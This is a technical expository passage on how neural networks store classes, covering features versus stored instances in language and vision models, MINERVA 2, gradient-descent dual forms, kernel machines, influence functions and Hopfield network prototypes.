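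Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and adding three days means turning by about 154 degrees. Neither coordinate of the circle is meaningful alone. With Monday at the far right, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position. The study found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months.

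This finding changes the definition of a feature more than it undermines the idea. A feature can occupy a plane, and the study extends feature superposition to such cases. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that the weekdays don't form a continuous ring, using 49,678 passages of ordinary text that end in a weekday. Some activations fall between two days, which could mean either that the model represents times between days or that the preceding text shifts all seven days together. To separate these explanations, the paper puts each of the seven days at the end of the same passage and compares the results. If the weekdays are separate spokes, they are closer to seven ordinary features than to one circular feature.

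### Mixtures of archetypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to test the idea that features are nearly perpendicular, and came to doubt it. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. It cuts each image into patches and represents each patch by 768 activations. Their autoencoder had 32,000 candidate features, used about eight per patch, and accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

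The remaining variance, up to 12%, could be noise, rare features or something that no short list of directions can capture. A good fit cannot show which of these it is, since even a small part of the variance may affect what the model does.

One of the most important features that Fel and colleagues found for recognising a rabbit was active everywhere in the image except on the rabbit. This activation disappeared when they removed the rabbit, so the feature was not a background detector. A class can therefore have a feature that is not a visible property of its members.

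Other results fitted the standard picture less well. Three features, which marked the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset, so they were not sparse. Some features formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The features' directions also became less perpendicular as the autoencoder trained, and many formed clusters. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder might cause this by devoting more features to parts of the space where activations vary most.

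They propose that the model describes a patch by its position among several sets of landmarks, which they call archetypes. A patch might be mostly rabbit among the animals, mostly brown among the colours and mostly fluffy among the textures. In symbols, with archetypes P₁, P₂, … for animals and Q₁, Q₂, … for colours, the activations are

x = (a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + …) + (b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂ + …) + …

The weights within each bracket are never negative and add up to 1, so a mixture cannot go beyond its archetypes, whereas an activation can always move further along a direction. This might explain why pushing activations ever further along a feature's direction eventually stops working.

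The five instances, each of which differs from the prototype on one unit, show how the two geometries differ. Each instance's values add up to 3, as do those of any mixture of the instances. The prototype's values add up to 5, so no mixture can produce it. The even mixture has 0.6 on every unit, so it points in the same direction as the prototype but is weaker. The prototype is therefore a stronger example than any instance if the class is a direction, but it falls outside the class if the class is the region between the five instances.

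Part of the case for archetypes comes from the model's design. Each attention head, a component that combines information from different patches, computes a weighted average, and the model adds the results from several heads, which has the same form as the equation. However, each head averages vectors from the current image, so the argument does not show that the same archetypes recur across images.

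The experimental evidence has a similar gap. Fel and colleagues rebuilt an image's patches from about ten archetypes with less error than their autoencoder did, but they chose those archetypes to suit that one image, so the archetypes do not yet describe a class. DINOv2's training method gives a better reason to expect shared landmarks, because it compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 learned prototypes. Most networks do not learn this way, so the result may not extend far beyond DINOv2.

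Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. They also prove that researchers generally cannot tell from one layer's activations which sets of archetypes produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments. To identify the right sets, researchers would need to look at how earlier layers built the activations.

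If the proposal is right, researchers have been using sparse autoencoders to look for the wrong shape. Much of the feature view would still hold, since rabbits, dogs and tables can share the part "brown among the colours".

### A skull without symmetry

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a problem that better tools would not solve. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the pixels are the instances. One regularity across them is that the left side nearly mirrors the right.

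The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights. It learned to reproduce the first network's finished picture by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing errors in small steps, and the result was effectively identical.

Kumar and colleagues could display the activity of every hidden unit as an image. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry in any of its 12 hidden layers, only in the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

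The second kind of organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent.

The disorder in the trained network probably does not come from examining it unit by unit. Kumar and colleagues also tried other directions in the activations and changed the weights in random combinations, and the disorder remained. They did not test every possible direction or use a sparse autoencoder, so the network could still contain the right features along directions that do not line up with its units.

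The comparison shows that a network can respond correctly to every instance without representing what the instances have in common, but not that this is usual. The network was trained on the whole picture and never had to predict a missing half, so nothing rewarded it for using the symmetry. But the people who bred the Picbreeder skull had selected symmetrical pictures long before a skull appeared.

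For larger models, Kumar and colleagues use odd failures as part of their evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. The image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Such failures suggest that the model has no single procedure for all cases, though an ape's hand may just be harder to draw.

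Studies of what happens inside models give firmer support. One network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tracked the board partly with rules for particular squares. One such rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 were occupied. Some of the network's features were therefore too narrow to express a rule of the game.

Other evidence suggests that models learn general features. For example, Deng and colleagues found that changing a "capital of" component affects answers about many countries. A model may well have general features for some regularities and a patchwork for others. GPT-4 added up the animals correctly, which could mean that it had learned a single procedure for addition or that its patchwork covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it starts to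 represent the symmetry they share.

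## Whether separate and superposed storage really differ

Exemplar models and added-trace memories make the same predictions about most of the experiments described so far. Kelly, Mewhort and West (2017) gave a mathematical reason for this in *The memory tesseract*. They proved that Hintzman's MINERVA 2, which keeps every trace separate, is equivalent to a memory that adds its traces together. But the combined memory is a fourth-order tensor, a table with four dimensions, which is much larger than a two-dimensional matrix of weights.

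### From a matrix to a tesseract

MINERVA 2 returns the sum of its traces, each weighted by the cube of its similarity to the cue. Without the cube, it would return the same result as a memory that adds its traces together in a matrix. Given a cue p, each trace t would contribute (p · t) tᵢ to unit i, before division by the number of units, N. Each term in that expression multiplies one number from the cue, pⱼ, by a product of two numbers from the trace, tⱼtᵢ. These products don't depend on the cue, so the memory can add them across traces to form the matrix before any cue arrives.

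The cube works the same way. Multiplying out (p · t)³ gives one term for every choice of three units j, k and l, so the memory has to add up products of four activations:

M(i, j, k, l) = sum over all traces of tᵢ tⱼ tₖ tₗ

echo on unit i = (1/N³) × sum over all j, k and l of M(i, j, k, l) pⱼ pₖ pₗ

The memory applies the table to the cue three times, once for each factor in the cube. It no longer stores separate traces, but it returns the same echo.

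For the five instances that each differ from a prototype on one unit, the table has 5⁴ = 625 entries. An entry is −3 if its four units are all different, 5 if every unit appears an even number of times (as in 1, 1, 2, 2), and 1 otherwise. With instance 1 as the cue, the sums are −121 for unit 1 and 127 for each of the other units. Dividing by 125 gives −0.97 and 1.02, the same values that MINERVA 2 returned from five separate records.

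The entries of −3 hold information that the matrix had lost. Presenting the prototype once would have produced the same weights between units but put +1 in every entry of the larger table. The five instances give −3 because any four units include the flipped one in four of the five instances.

One limit of the proof is that it requires dividing by the same N for every trace, whereas Hintzman divides by the number of properties known in the cue, the trace or both. The two rules give the same result if no properties are missing, but otherwise the choice matters. Reichle, Veldre and colleagues (2022) show this in *A Neural Implementation of MINERVA 2*, using words stored in ten letter positions. With a fixed N, "cat" can have a similarity of at most 0.3 to its own trace, and "leopard" at most 0.7.

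The table also gives only the content of the echo. Hintzman used the echo's intensity as a signal of familiarity, and computing it requires another table with n³ entries for n units. The first table is not enough because reversing every sign in a trace reverses the trace's contribution to the intensity but leaves all the products of four of its values unchanged.

### The price of a sharp similarity function

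The size of the table depends on how sharply the memory distinguishes good matches from poor ones:

| a trace's influence grows with | dimensions of the table | entries for 23 units | entries for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| its overlap with the cue | 2 | 529 | 1 million |
| the square of the overlap | 3 | 12,167 | 1 billion |
| the cube of the overlap | 4 | 279,841 | 1 trillion |

Hintzman's main simulations stored 18 instances of 23 properties each, or 414 numbers. The equivalent table needs 14,950 numbers, even if entries that differ only in the order of their four units are stored once. Separate storage therefore takes less space when there are fewer than 650 instances.

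Higher powers soon become impractical to store this way. *A Neuro-mimetic Realization of the Common Model of Cognition via Hebbian Learning* (2023) uses MINERVA 2 with a power of 100. The equivalent table would have 101 dimensions, and with 23 units it could hold about 10²⁴ different values. An exponential similarity function, such as the one in Nosofsky's model, is a sum of infinitely many powers, so no finite table of this kind can reproduce it exactly for continuous inputs.

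In a matrix of fixed size, a trace's influence can therefore only be proportional to its overlap with the cue. The proof does not show that Knapp and Anderson's matrix is equivalent to MINERVA 2. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the number of patterns a memory can hold also grows with the power to which the overlap is raised.

We can rearrange the larger table into an ordinary outer-product memory, a matrix that links pairs of units to pairs of units, so that each input stands for a combination such as "large and red". McClelland and Rumelhart needed context-sensitive encodings of this kind to store patterns that their simpler network could not. A modeller can thus sharpen the similarity function by changing the encoding, while still adding all the traces together.

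### Same answers, different memories

Kelly and West, in *A Framework for Computational Models of Human Memory*, conclude that the choice between separate and combined storage is practical rather than theoretical, so a modeller can choose whichever is easier to compute at the scale of the task. They still think human memory is probably a combined store, partly because such stores are easy to build from neurons.

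Reichle and colleagues question that last step. They argue that the brain may have plenty of underused neurons to recruit, so it could dedicate a new neuron to each experience, which Kelly, Mewhort and West had thought implausible. They also describe a network that gives each experience its own unit or group of units and stores the trace in the connections to it.

If two memories return the same echo for every cue, comparing cues with echoes cannot distinguish them. But they would respond differently to damage. Destroying one unit in Reichle and colleagues' network could erase a single experience, while destroying part of the combined table would slightly distort many. Removing one dog from a separate store only requires deleting its record, whereas removing it from the combined table requires knowing its pattern and subtracting the corresponding products.

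### A layer as a record of its training

Gradient descent also builds up weights by adding outer products. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) apply this fact, known since the 1960s for simpler networks, to the layers of deep ones. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. At each training step t, the layer receives an input xₜ and an error signal eₜ, which gives the direction and size of the correction to its output. After T steps,

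W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

W x = W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + e₂(x₂ · x) + … + e_T(x_T · x),

where W₀ contains the random starting weights. The first line describes superposed storage and the second a comparison with every training example. They are equal for any input.

The earlier example of interference shows how this works. A unit learned to produce +1 for pattern a, (+1, +1, +1), then −1 for pattern b, (+1, +1, −1), then +1 for a again. The three corrections were 0.33, −0.44 and 0.15, so its response to any new pattern x is

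0.48 (a · x) − 0.44 (b · x).

In MINERVA 2, one trace determines both when an instance has influence and what it contributes. Here the input determines when, and the error signal determines what. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that storage and retrieval make different demands on a memory, and that classical similarity-based models cannot use a different representation for each. A memory can do this if it has separate "keys" for matching and "values" for output.

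Irie and colleagues recorded every input to each layer of a network while it learned to classify handwritten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 800 units and reached 97% accuracy. Training took 3,000 weight updates with 128 images each, so the record held 384,000 inputs per layer, or roughly 920 million numbers in total. The network had about 1.3 million weights.

For each test image, they added up its overlaps with the training examples of each digit. The table shows how often the digit with the highest total was the network's answer or the correct one:

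| layer | network right: total matches its answer | network wrong: total matches its answer | network wrong: total matches the correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| last | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

The overlaps also predict the network's mistakes, though less reliably than its correct answers. They predict better in later layers, where the inputs are patterns the network has learned to produce, than in the first layer, where the inputs are raw pixels. The single closest examples were often misleading, and one image of a 6 matched some zeros as strongly as it matched other sixes.

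A second experiment trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothes, after which its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The network classified one image of a 1 as class 3, the label shared by the digit 3 and dresses. In the last layer, the dresses had the highest total overlap. Irie and colleagues point out that nothing is forgotten in the dual form, since the sum still includes all the contributions from the digits. Leaving out the contributions from the clothes would restore the earlier performance. But the network has only the sum, so identifying which contributions to leave out would require a separate record.

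They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. For a sentence about a warship beginning "Her principal", the closest training passages were about other warships and had words such as "main" and "secondary" in the same place. "Her first hit song", from an article about a singer, was not among them. The layer's similarity function evidently depended on the topic of the sentence as well as its form.

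These overlaps leave out the other half of the formula, the error signals. An example that the network already handles well has an error signal close to zero, so it contributes little even if it overlaps strongly with the test case. Irie and colleagues weighted the overlaps by the size of the error signals and found no consistent trend, perhaps because this weighting leaves out the signals' direction.

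### What the equivalence cannot explain

The dual form holds for any linear layer trained this way, whatever the network has learned. We therefore cannot use it to determine whether the network generalizes from memorised instances or from features.

The error signals depend on the whole training history. Pattern a received a correction of 0.33 the first time, when the weights were zero. It needed a second correction, of 0.15, only because b had disturbed the response. If b had come first, the first correction for a would have been 0.44, so the "record" of a partly reflects what the network had learned from other patterns.

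In a deep network, the stored inputs also change, because a hidden layer receives each photograph as the pattern the earlier layers currently produce. The same photograph of a dog therefore leaves different records early and late in training. If the earlier layers have learned to detect fur, the patterns for two furry dogs overlap because both dogs activate the fur detector. The sum over instances is still correct, but the features explain why the network treats those instances as similar.

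### Gradient descent as a kernel machine

Irie and colleagues treat each layer separately. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) makes a similar argument about the whole network. A kernel machine uses a similarity function, called its kernel, to compare a new case with training examples, and outputs a weighted sum of those similarities plus a constant.

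To compare two inputs, Domingos uses the gradient of the output, written ∇f(x), which lists how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly. The kernel at a given moment in training is the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

When the network learns from an example xₙ, it moves its weights along ∇f(xₙ). The output for another input x therefore changes in proportion to K(x, xₙ). Adding up these changes over training gives

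final output for x = starting output for x − sum over steps and examples of η × L′ₙ × K(x, xₙ),

where η is the size of the steps and L′ₙ is the rate at which the loss on example n changes with the output. If the steps are infinitely small, the sum becomes an integral and the formula is exact. In a linear model, K is just the dot product of the inputs, as in the outer-product memory.

Domingos concludes that a deep network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, each represented by its gradients. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, because on his account gradient descent only selects features from a space that the architecture defines.

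One objection is to Domingos's use of the term "kernel machine". In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has a fixed coefficient, but in Domingos's theorem the coefficients also depend on the new input, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find that dependence hard to interpret, and note that it is the network's rate of change at each moment of training that is exactly a kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, describe Domingos's result as a collection of kernel machines rather than a single one.

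Bell and colleagues also found that the step sizes used in practice cause significant errors in the formula. They derived an exact version for classifiers, with constant coefficients, by treating the logarithm of each class's probability as the network's output. But this output becomes less sensitive to the weights as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so an example's gradient shrinks as the network learns it, and the training history moves from the coefficients into the kernel.

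Real training also uses random batches of examples and more elaborate update rules. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to random batches and several of these rules, including the widely used Adam method. Their version describes the average output over random batches, with an error proportional to the step size, and assumes activation functions smoother than the ReLU. The formula now covers much of ordinary practice, but it still doesn't explain what makes two inputs similar.

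### Fixed and learned similarity

A very small network shows how training can change the kernel. It computes f(x) = a(w · x), where w is a list of weights on three inputs and a is a single weight on the result. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (w · x)(w · x′) + a²(x · x′).

The first term multiplies how strongly x and x′ activate the direction w, so it is large when both inputs have the feature that w detects. The second term compares the inputs as wholes.

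Suppose the network trains on all eight patterns of +1s and −1s and has to return the value of the first unit. The pattern (+1, +1, +1) has a dot product of 1 with both (+1, −1, +1), which agrees with it on the first unit, and (−1, +1, +1), which does not. If w starts at zero and the training steps are very small, the kernel changes as follows:

| starting value of a | both similarities before training | after training, agrees on unit 1 | after training, differs on unit 1 |
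|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.02 | 100.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.01 |

All three networks end up computing the same function. With a large starting weight, the similarity function hardly changes and the network learns by combining its examples in suitable proportions, whereas a network with a small starting weight comes to rely only on the first unit. Kruschke's ALCOVE made a similar change by adjusting its attention to each dimension, but here ordinary training of the weights produces the change.

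Very wide networks can behave like the one with the large starting weight. In a standard limit where the network's width goes to infinity, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, does not change. A network in this limit fits the exemplar view closely, because it compares each new case with the training examples using a fixed rule.

According to *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, such a network cannot learn features either. Its output sums contributions from a huge number of hidden units, so tiny changes in each can change it. A hidden unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist before training began. A commenter objects that features may be combinations of many units, and that some combinations do change. The author concedes this for some combinations but replies that the kernel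 stays fixed, so learning one task helps little with another. The post also describes a different infinite-width limit, due to Greg Yang, in which hidden units do learn.

Networks of ordinary width seem to change their similarity functions during training. Guo and colleagues report that the kernel develops a structure that reflects the classes, and cite evidence that the best networks perform much better than the corresponding fixed kernels. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on either side of a line. Its kernel stretched the space near the boundary, so that a point's nearest neighbours mostly had the same label.

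Domingos's doubt about learned representations is therefore convincing only when the kernel is fixed. If training changes the kernel so that furry animals become more similar, the network has learned what defenders of the feature view would call a fur feature, and the same weights can be correctly described as storing instances and as encoding learned features.

Domingos's formula also doesn't determine how far a network can generalize. Courtois and colleagues trained networks to fill in the inside of a shape from its outline, which requires tracking whether the number of boundary crossings so far is odd or even. One large network was almost perfect on familiar kinds of shape but failed on a much more complicated one. They then built a network whose architecture suited the correct procedure for a one-dimensional version of the task. Narrow versions of this network didn't learn the procedure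 unless they started close to the solution. Wider versions trained on inputs with 10 crossings had an error of only about 10⁻⁷ on inputs with 20. The formula applies to both failures and successes of this kind, so a network that can be written as a sum over its training examples may still respond well to inputs far from them.

### Testing dependence on particular examples

A more practical way to find out whether a response depends on a particular dog is to remove that dog from the training data, train the network again and compare the responses. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If the network has reached a minimum of its average loss over n examples, removing example z changes the weights by approximately

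(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss on a test case gives the estimated effect on that case. The calculation is another comparison of gradients, but H⁻¹ takes account of how the other examples constrain the weights.

We can check the influence formula on the average of the five instances, which is 0.6 on every unit. Removing instance 1 and averaging the other four raises unit 1 by 0.4 and lowers the others by 0.1. The formula gives 0.32 and −0.08, which is close for such a small class. The estimates are less certain for a large network, because researchers can only approximate H⁻¹ and training often stops before reaching a minimum.

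A response that depends heavily on one or two training examples suggests memorisation. When thousands of dog examples each have a small influence, the response could come from either a sum of stored traces or a learned feature, because many examples help to build both.

Influence also differs from the contributions in the dual form. Suppose a network that fully corrects each error is trained on pattern a twice in a row. The first presentation makes the whole weight change and the second makes none, so the first accounts for the entire contribution in the dual form. But if we remove the first presentation and retrain, the second makes the same change and the final weights are identical, so by the retraining test neither presentation has any influence on its own.

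## When stored instances merge into one class pattern

Adding traces can erase the record of each instance while strengthening what the instances have in common. Researchers have worked out the conditions for this in most detail for the Hopfield network, a memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. The small memory that turned each of the five instances into their prototype was a Hopfield network with five units.

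### Attractors and capacity

As in that small memory, the weight between two units is the sum of the products of their activations in the stored patterns. Starting from a cue, such as a damaged pattern, the network sets one unit at a time to the sign of its total input. Each state s of the network has an energy:

E = −(sum over all pairs of units i and j of Wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ).

Setting a unit to the sign of its input never raises the energy, so the network eventually settles in a state where changing any one unit would not lower the energy. Storage works if the stored patterns are attractors, meaning that they are such states and the network reaches them from nearby cues.

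Suppose a network of N units stores K random patterns and starts from one of them. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value with a strength of about N. The other patterns push in random directions, and their combined push typically has a strength of √(KN). The correct push is therefore typically √(N/K) times as strong as the combined push. With 138 patterns in 1,000 units, this ratio is 2.7, and the other patterns reverse about 0.4% of the units. With many more patterns, the wrong units make other units wrong, and the network loses nearly all its patterns at once.

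The estimated capacity of about 0.138 patterns per unit has hardly changed since the 1980s. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) reports that Hopfield's own estimate was 0.14 and that later calculations gave 0.1379 and 0.1382. A network of N units can recall only about N/(2 ln N) patterns without any errors, which is 72 for 1,000 units.

A Hopfield network can also have stable states that nobody stored, called spurious states. Some are mixtures, in which each unit takes the value it has in most of, say, three stored patterns. A mixture of three random patterns agrees with each of them on about three quarters of the units. Spurious states are usually a nuisance because a cue can lead the network to a pattern that never occurred.

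### A prototype from many examples

A prototype that the network never met is also a state that nobody stored. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, worked out when such a prototype becomes stable. They made n examples of it by flipping each unit with probability p. The product of two units in an example matches their product in the prototype if neither unit has flipped or both have. On average, n examples therefore contribute as much to the weights as

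n(1 − 2p)²

copies of the prototype would. With 100 examples and p = 0.2, this is equivalent to 36 copies. With p = 0.4 it is only 4, and with p = 0.5 the examples are random and contribute nothing.

The other stored patterns can disrupt the prototype. If they are random, and the network has stored K patterns in all, the push towards the prototype is

n(1 − 2p)² √(N/K)

times as strong as a typical disturbance. For a single undistorted pattern, n is 1 and p is 0, which gives the ordinary ratio of √(N/K). In a network of 250 units with 1,000 unrelated patterns, about 11 examples with p = 0.15 would bring the ratio to 2.7, compared with about 34 examples with p = 0.3.

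These figures are optimistic, because the formula replaces the examples' deviations with their average. A few noisy examples may happen to share a deviation, which the network then treats as part of the class. McAlister and colleagues found that their simulations fell short of the theory in some respects. They suggest this happened because the simulations used small numbers of examples and units.

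Similar averaging explains why the network forgets the examples. Where an example differs from the prototype, its own trace supports the difference with a strength of 1 (in units of N), while the other examples' traces support the prototype's value with an average strength of (n − 1)(1 − 2p)³. If p is 0.2, this average exceeds 1 once there are six examples, and the network starts to replace each example's distinctive values with the prototype's.

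The change from examples to prototype is gradual. *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks* (Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues, 2021) found that a Hopfield network given few examples stores each one as a separate energy minimum. With more examples, new minima appear near the prototype and coexist with the old ones. Eventually the examples' minima merge into a single minimum at the prototype. Noisier examples raise the number needed for this to happen.

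Agliari and colleagues also trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with a layer of hidden units, on the same examples. They gave it one hidden unit per class and labeled each example with its class. It needed as many examples as the Hopfield network before it did better on prototypes than on the examples themselves, although the Hopfield network had no labels and only added the examples together. In this simple setting, a dedicated unit for each class did not reduce the number of examples needed.

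### One prototype and several

In their first experiment, McAlister and colleagues stored examples of one prototype in a network of 250 units, together with up to 1,000 random patterns, about 29 times the network's ordinary capacity. Across 100,000 trials, they started the network from noisy versions of the prototype and recorded where it settled. With 1,000 random patterns and few examples, the most common final state was far from the prototype even when p was only 0.15. With enough examples, nearly every trial ended in a single state that was almost exactly the prototype.

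The network can therefore recall what a class has in common even when it holds far too many patterns to recall them individually. But all the trials started near the prototype, so they do not show how often the network would reach it from other starting points.

Their other experiments used several prototypes and no unrelated patterns. The theory predicts a capacity of about 0.138 prototypes per unit, however many examples each prototype has. With 0.05 prototypes per unit, the network recalled the prototypes reliably even from noisy examples. Near the predicted capacity, it needed many examples with little noise, and recall was noticeably inaccurate when p was 0.3 or more. With 0.5 prototypes per unit, it failed, and adding examples did not help.

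Stojnic's calculations, which match simulations with about 1,000 units, also show that the capacity for prototypes depends on the number and quality of the examples. The figure of 0.138 is therefore best read as the capacity under ideal conditions.

Some evidence suggests that these prototypes differ from other spurious states in more than name. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, stored 100 examples of each of 20 prototypes in networks of 256 units. They trained simple classifiers to tell prototypes from other spurious states using only how strongly each unit's input supported its current value. Classifiers trained on states from 10 networks also worked on states from 100 new networks. In the earlier study, the support was fairly even across a prototype's units, whereas other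 spurious states had a very stable core and many weakly supported units.

### What addition cannot do alone

A Hopfield network adds up its traces, but it also applies a threshold to each unit. McAlister and colleagues argue that a purely linear memory, which has no threshold, cannot support prototypes in a useful way. Their example is a memory that Teuvo Kohonen proposed in 1972. If the orthogonal cues q¹ and q² retrieve x¹ and x², then

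W(αq¹ + βq²) = αx¹ + βx²

for any α and β. The memory returns every mixture as readily as any other, so no single mixture can represent the class.

This is compatible with Knapp and Anderson's results. Their linear memory responded strongly to prototypes it had never been shown, but a pattern can produce a strong response without being a stable state. In the five-instance memory with self-connections, the prototype is the strongest direction in the weights, but the output still contains some of the differences between instances. When the self-connections are removed, the threshold eliminates those differences and leaves a single final state.

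### Features that nobody stored

So far, each example has been a noisy copy of one prototype. But a dog is more like a combination of properties, each shared with different animals. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) studies what a Hopfield network does with examples of this kind.

They started with D hidden features, each a random pattern of +1s and −1s over the N units. To make an example, they multiplied each feature by a random coefficient, added the results and took the sign on each unit:

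x = sign(c₁f¹ + c₂f² + … + c_D f^D).

The network stores P such examples by the usual rule and never receives the features themselves. Its behavior depends on the number of examples per unit (α = P/N) and the number of features per unit (α_D = D/N).

When α is small, the examples are attractors, but the network can store fewer of them than if they were independent, because they share features. As α grows, the network enters a phase in which its attractors resemble neither the examples nor the features. An ordinary Hopfield network with random patterns stays in this phase however many patterns are added. In this network, however, if α_D is below about 0.138, the hidden features abruptly become stable once enough examples are added.

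The arithmetic is simple if we leave out the sign function. For one example, the product of the activations of units i and j is a sum of terms such as c₁c₂ f¹ᵢ f²ⱼ. Over many examples, c₁c₂ is positive as often as it is negative, so terms that combine two different features average out. Terms that pair a feature with itself contain c₁² or c₂², which are never negative, so they accumulate. The total comes close to

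f¹ᵢ f¹ⱼ + f²ᵢ f²ⱼ + … + f^Dᵢ f^Dⱼ,

multiplied by a constant. These are the weights the network would have if someone had stored the features directly. Taking the sign changes the constant but not the result, which explains why the network can hold about 0.138 features per unit when it has a very large number of examples.

In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of 32,000 units and built each example from only L of the features, with coefficients of +1 or −1. After the features had become stable, adding more examples made the training examples stable again. At nearly the same point, examples that the network had never stored, but that were built from the same features, also became stable.

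| examples per unit | stable states |
|---|---|
| few | training examples |
| more | neither examples nor features |
| many | features |
| still more | features, training examples and unseen examples |

If the network had simply recovered its original records, the unseen examples would not have become stable. Kalaj and colleagues explain both changes by mixtures. Once the weights store the features, mixtures of them can be stable, just as mixtures of stored patterns can be in an ordinary Hopfield network. An example built from three features is a mixture of those three, whether or not it was in the training set. Their calculations for mixtures of three, five and seven features predicted the simulated transitions well. (Mixtures of an even number are unstable, because their features can tie.)

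Mixtures of more features require more training examples. The number of features is also limited, because the main source of noise, relative to the signal, grows as √(LD/N), where D is the number of features, L is the number each example uses, and N is the number of units. Leaving out constants, 300 features in 10,000 units give a noise of 0.3 if each example uses three features, but 3 if each uses all 300. The number of features can therefore grow in proportion to N if each example uses a fixed number of them, but only in proportion to √N if each uses them all.

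These results partly answer the question about adding traces together. Addition followed by a threshold can produce the prototype when the examples are noisy copies of it. The same procedure can produce features when the examples are combinations of them, even though nobody specified those features and the learning rule doesn't search for a decomposition.

Still, this is a limited kind of feature learning. The hidden features were patterns of +1s and −1s, like the network's own states. Without that restriction, other sets of directions could produce the same summed weights, so addition alone would not identify the original features. Negri and colleagues also tested each feature by starting the network from it. Kalaj and colleagues note that a network started at random will probably settle in an unrelated state, and that there is no known way to find the features without some information about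 them.

The unseen examples avoid this problem, since the network can leave a new example unchanged even if no one knows its features. But the researchers chose the combinations at random, so their experiments do not show whether a network would reject a combination that breaks a rule, such as a dog with gills.

### From features to prototypes in a digit classifier

In an ordinary Hopfield network, a stored pattern x lowers the energy in proportion to the square of its overlap with the current state. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a power n:

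E = −[(x¹ · s)ⁿ + (x² · s)ⁿ + …].

In another version, negative overlaps count as zero. A pattern's influence on a unit depends on the slope of this function, so n = 4 corresponds roughly to the cubing in Hintzman's MINERVA 2. A larger n favours close matches even more.

A sharper energy function keeps similar patterns from merging. Krotov and Hopfield stored 2,000 random patterns in 100 units, far more than an ordinary Hopfield network can hold. The network could not recall them when the energy function's exponent, n, was 2 or 3. It usually recalled them perfectly when n was 4, and from n = 5 upwards all 10,000 random starting states led to a stored pattern.

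The sharper function also solves the exclusive-or problem. If a network stores the four correct combinations of two inputs and an output, the squared overlaps add up to 12 whether the answer is right or wrong, while the cubed overlaps add up to 24 for the right answer and −24 for the wrong one.

Krotov and Hopfield then used the energy function to classify handwritten digits. This time the network learned its 2,000 memories instead of storing training images. The memories started as random patterns, and backpropagation changed them until they classified the digits well. The network is equivalent to one with a single hidden layer, in which each memory supplies the weights into and out of one hidden unit. A ReLU, the usual activation function for such units, corresponds to n = 2.

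When n was 2 or 3, the memories did not look like digits. Most of them supported three to five different digits, and many memories contributed to each decision, as we would expect if they were features. When n was 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% of the memories supported only one digit. For over 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, a single memory contributed clearly more than any other.

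Accuracy changed little as n increased. The error rate was about 1.6% at n = 2, slightly lower at n = 3, and still competitive at n around 20. Two networks can therefore classify digits about equally well even if one combines features and the other relies mainly on the best-matching prototype.

This is compatible with the work on ordinary Hopfield networks, where prototypes formed at n = 2, because the two studies use the word "prototype" differently. McAlister and colleagues use it for a stable state produced by many summed examples, while Krotov and Hopfield use it for a memory that training has shaped to resemble a whole digit.

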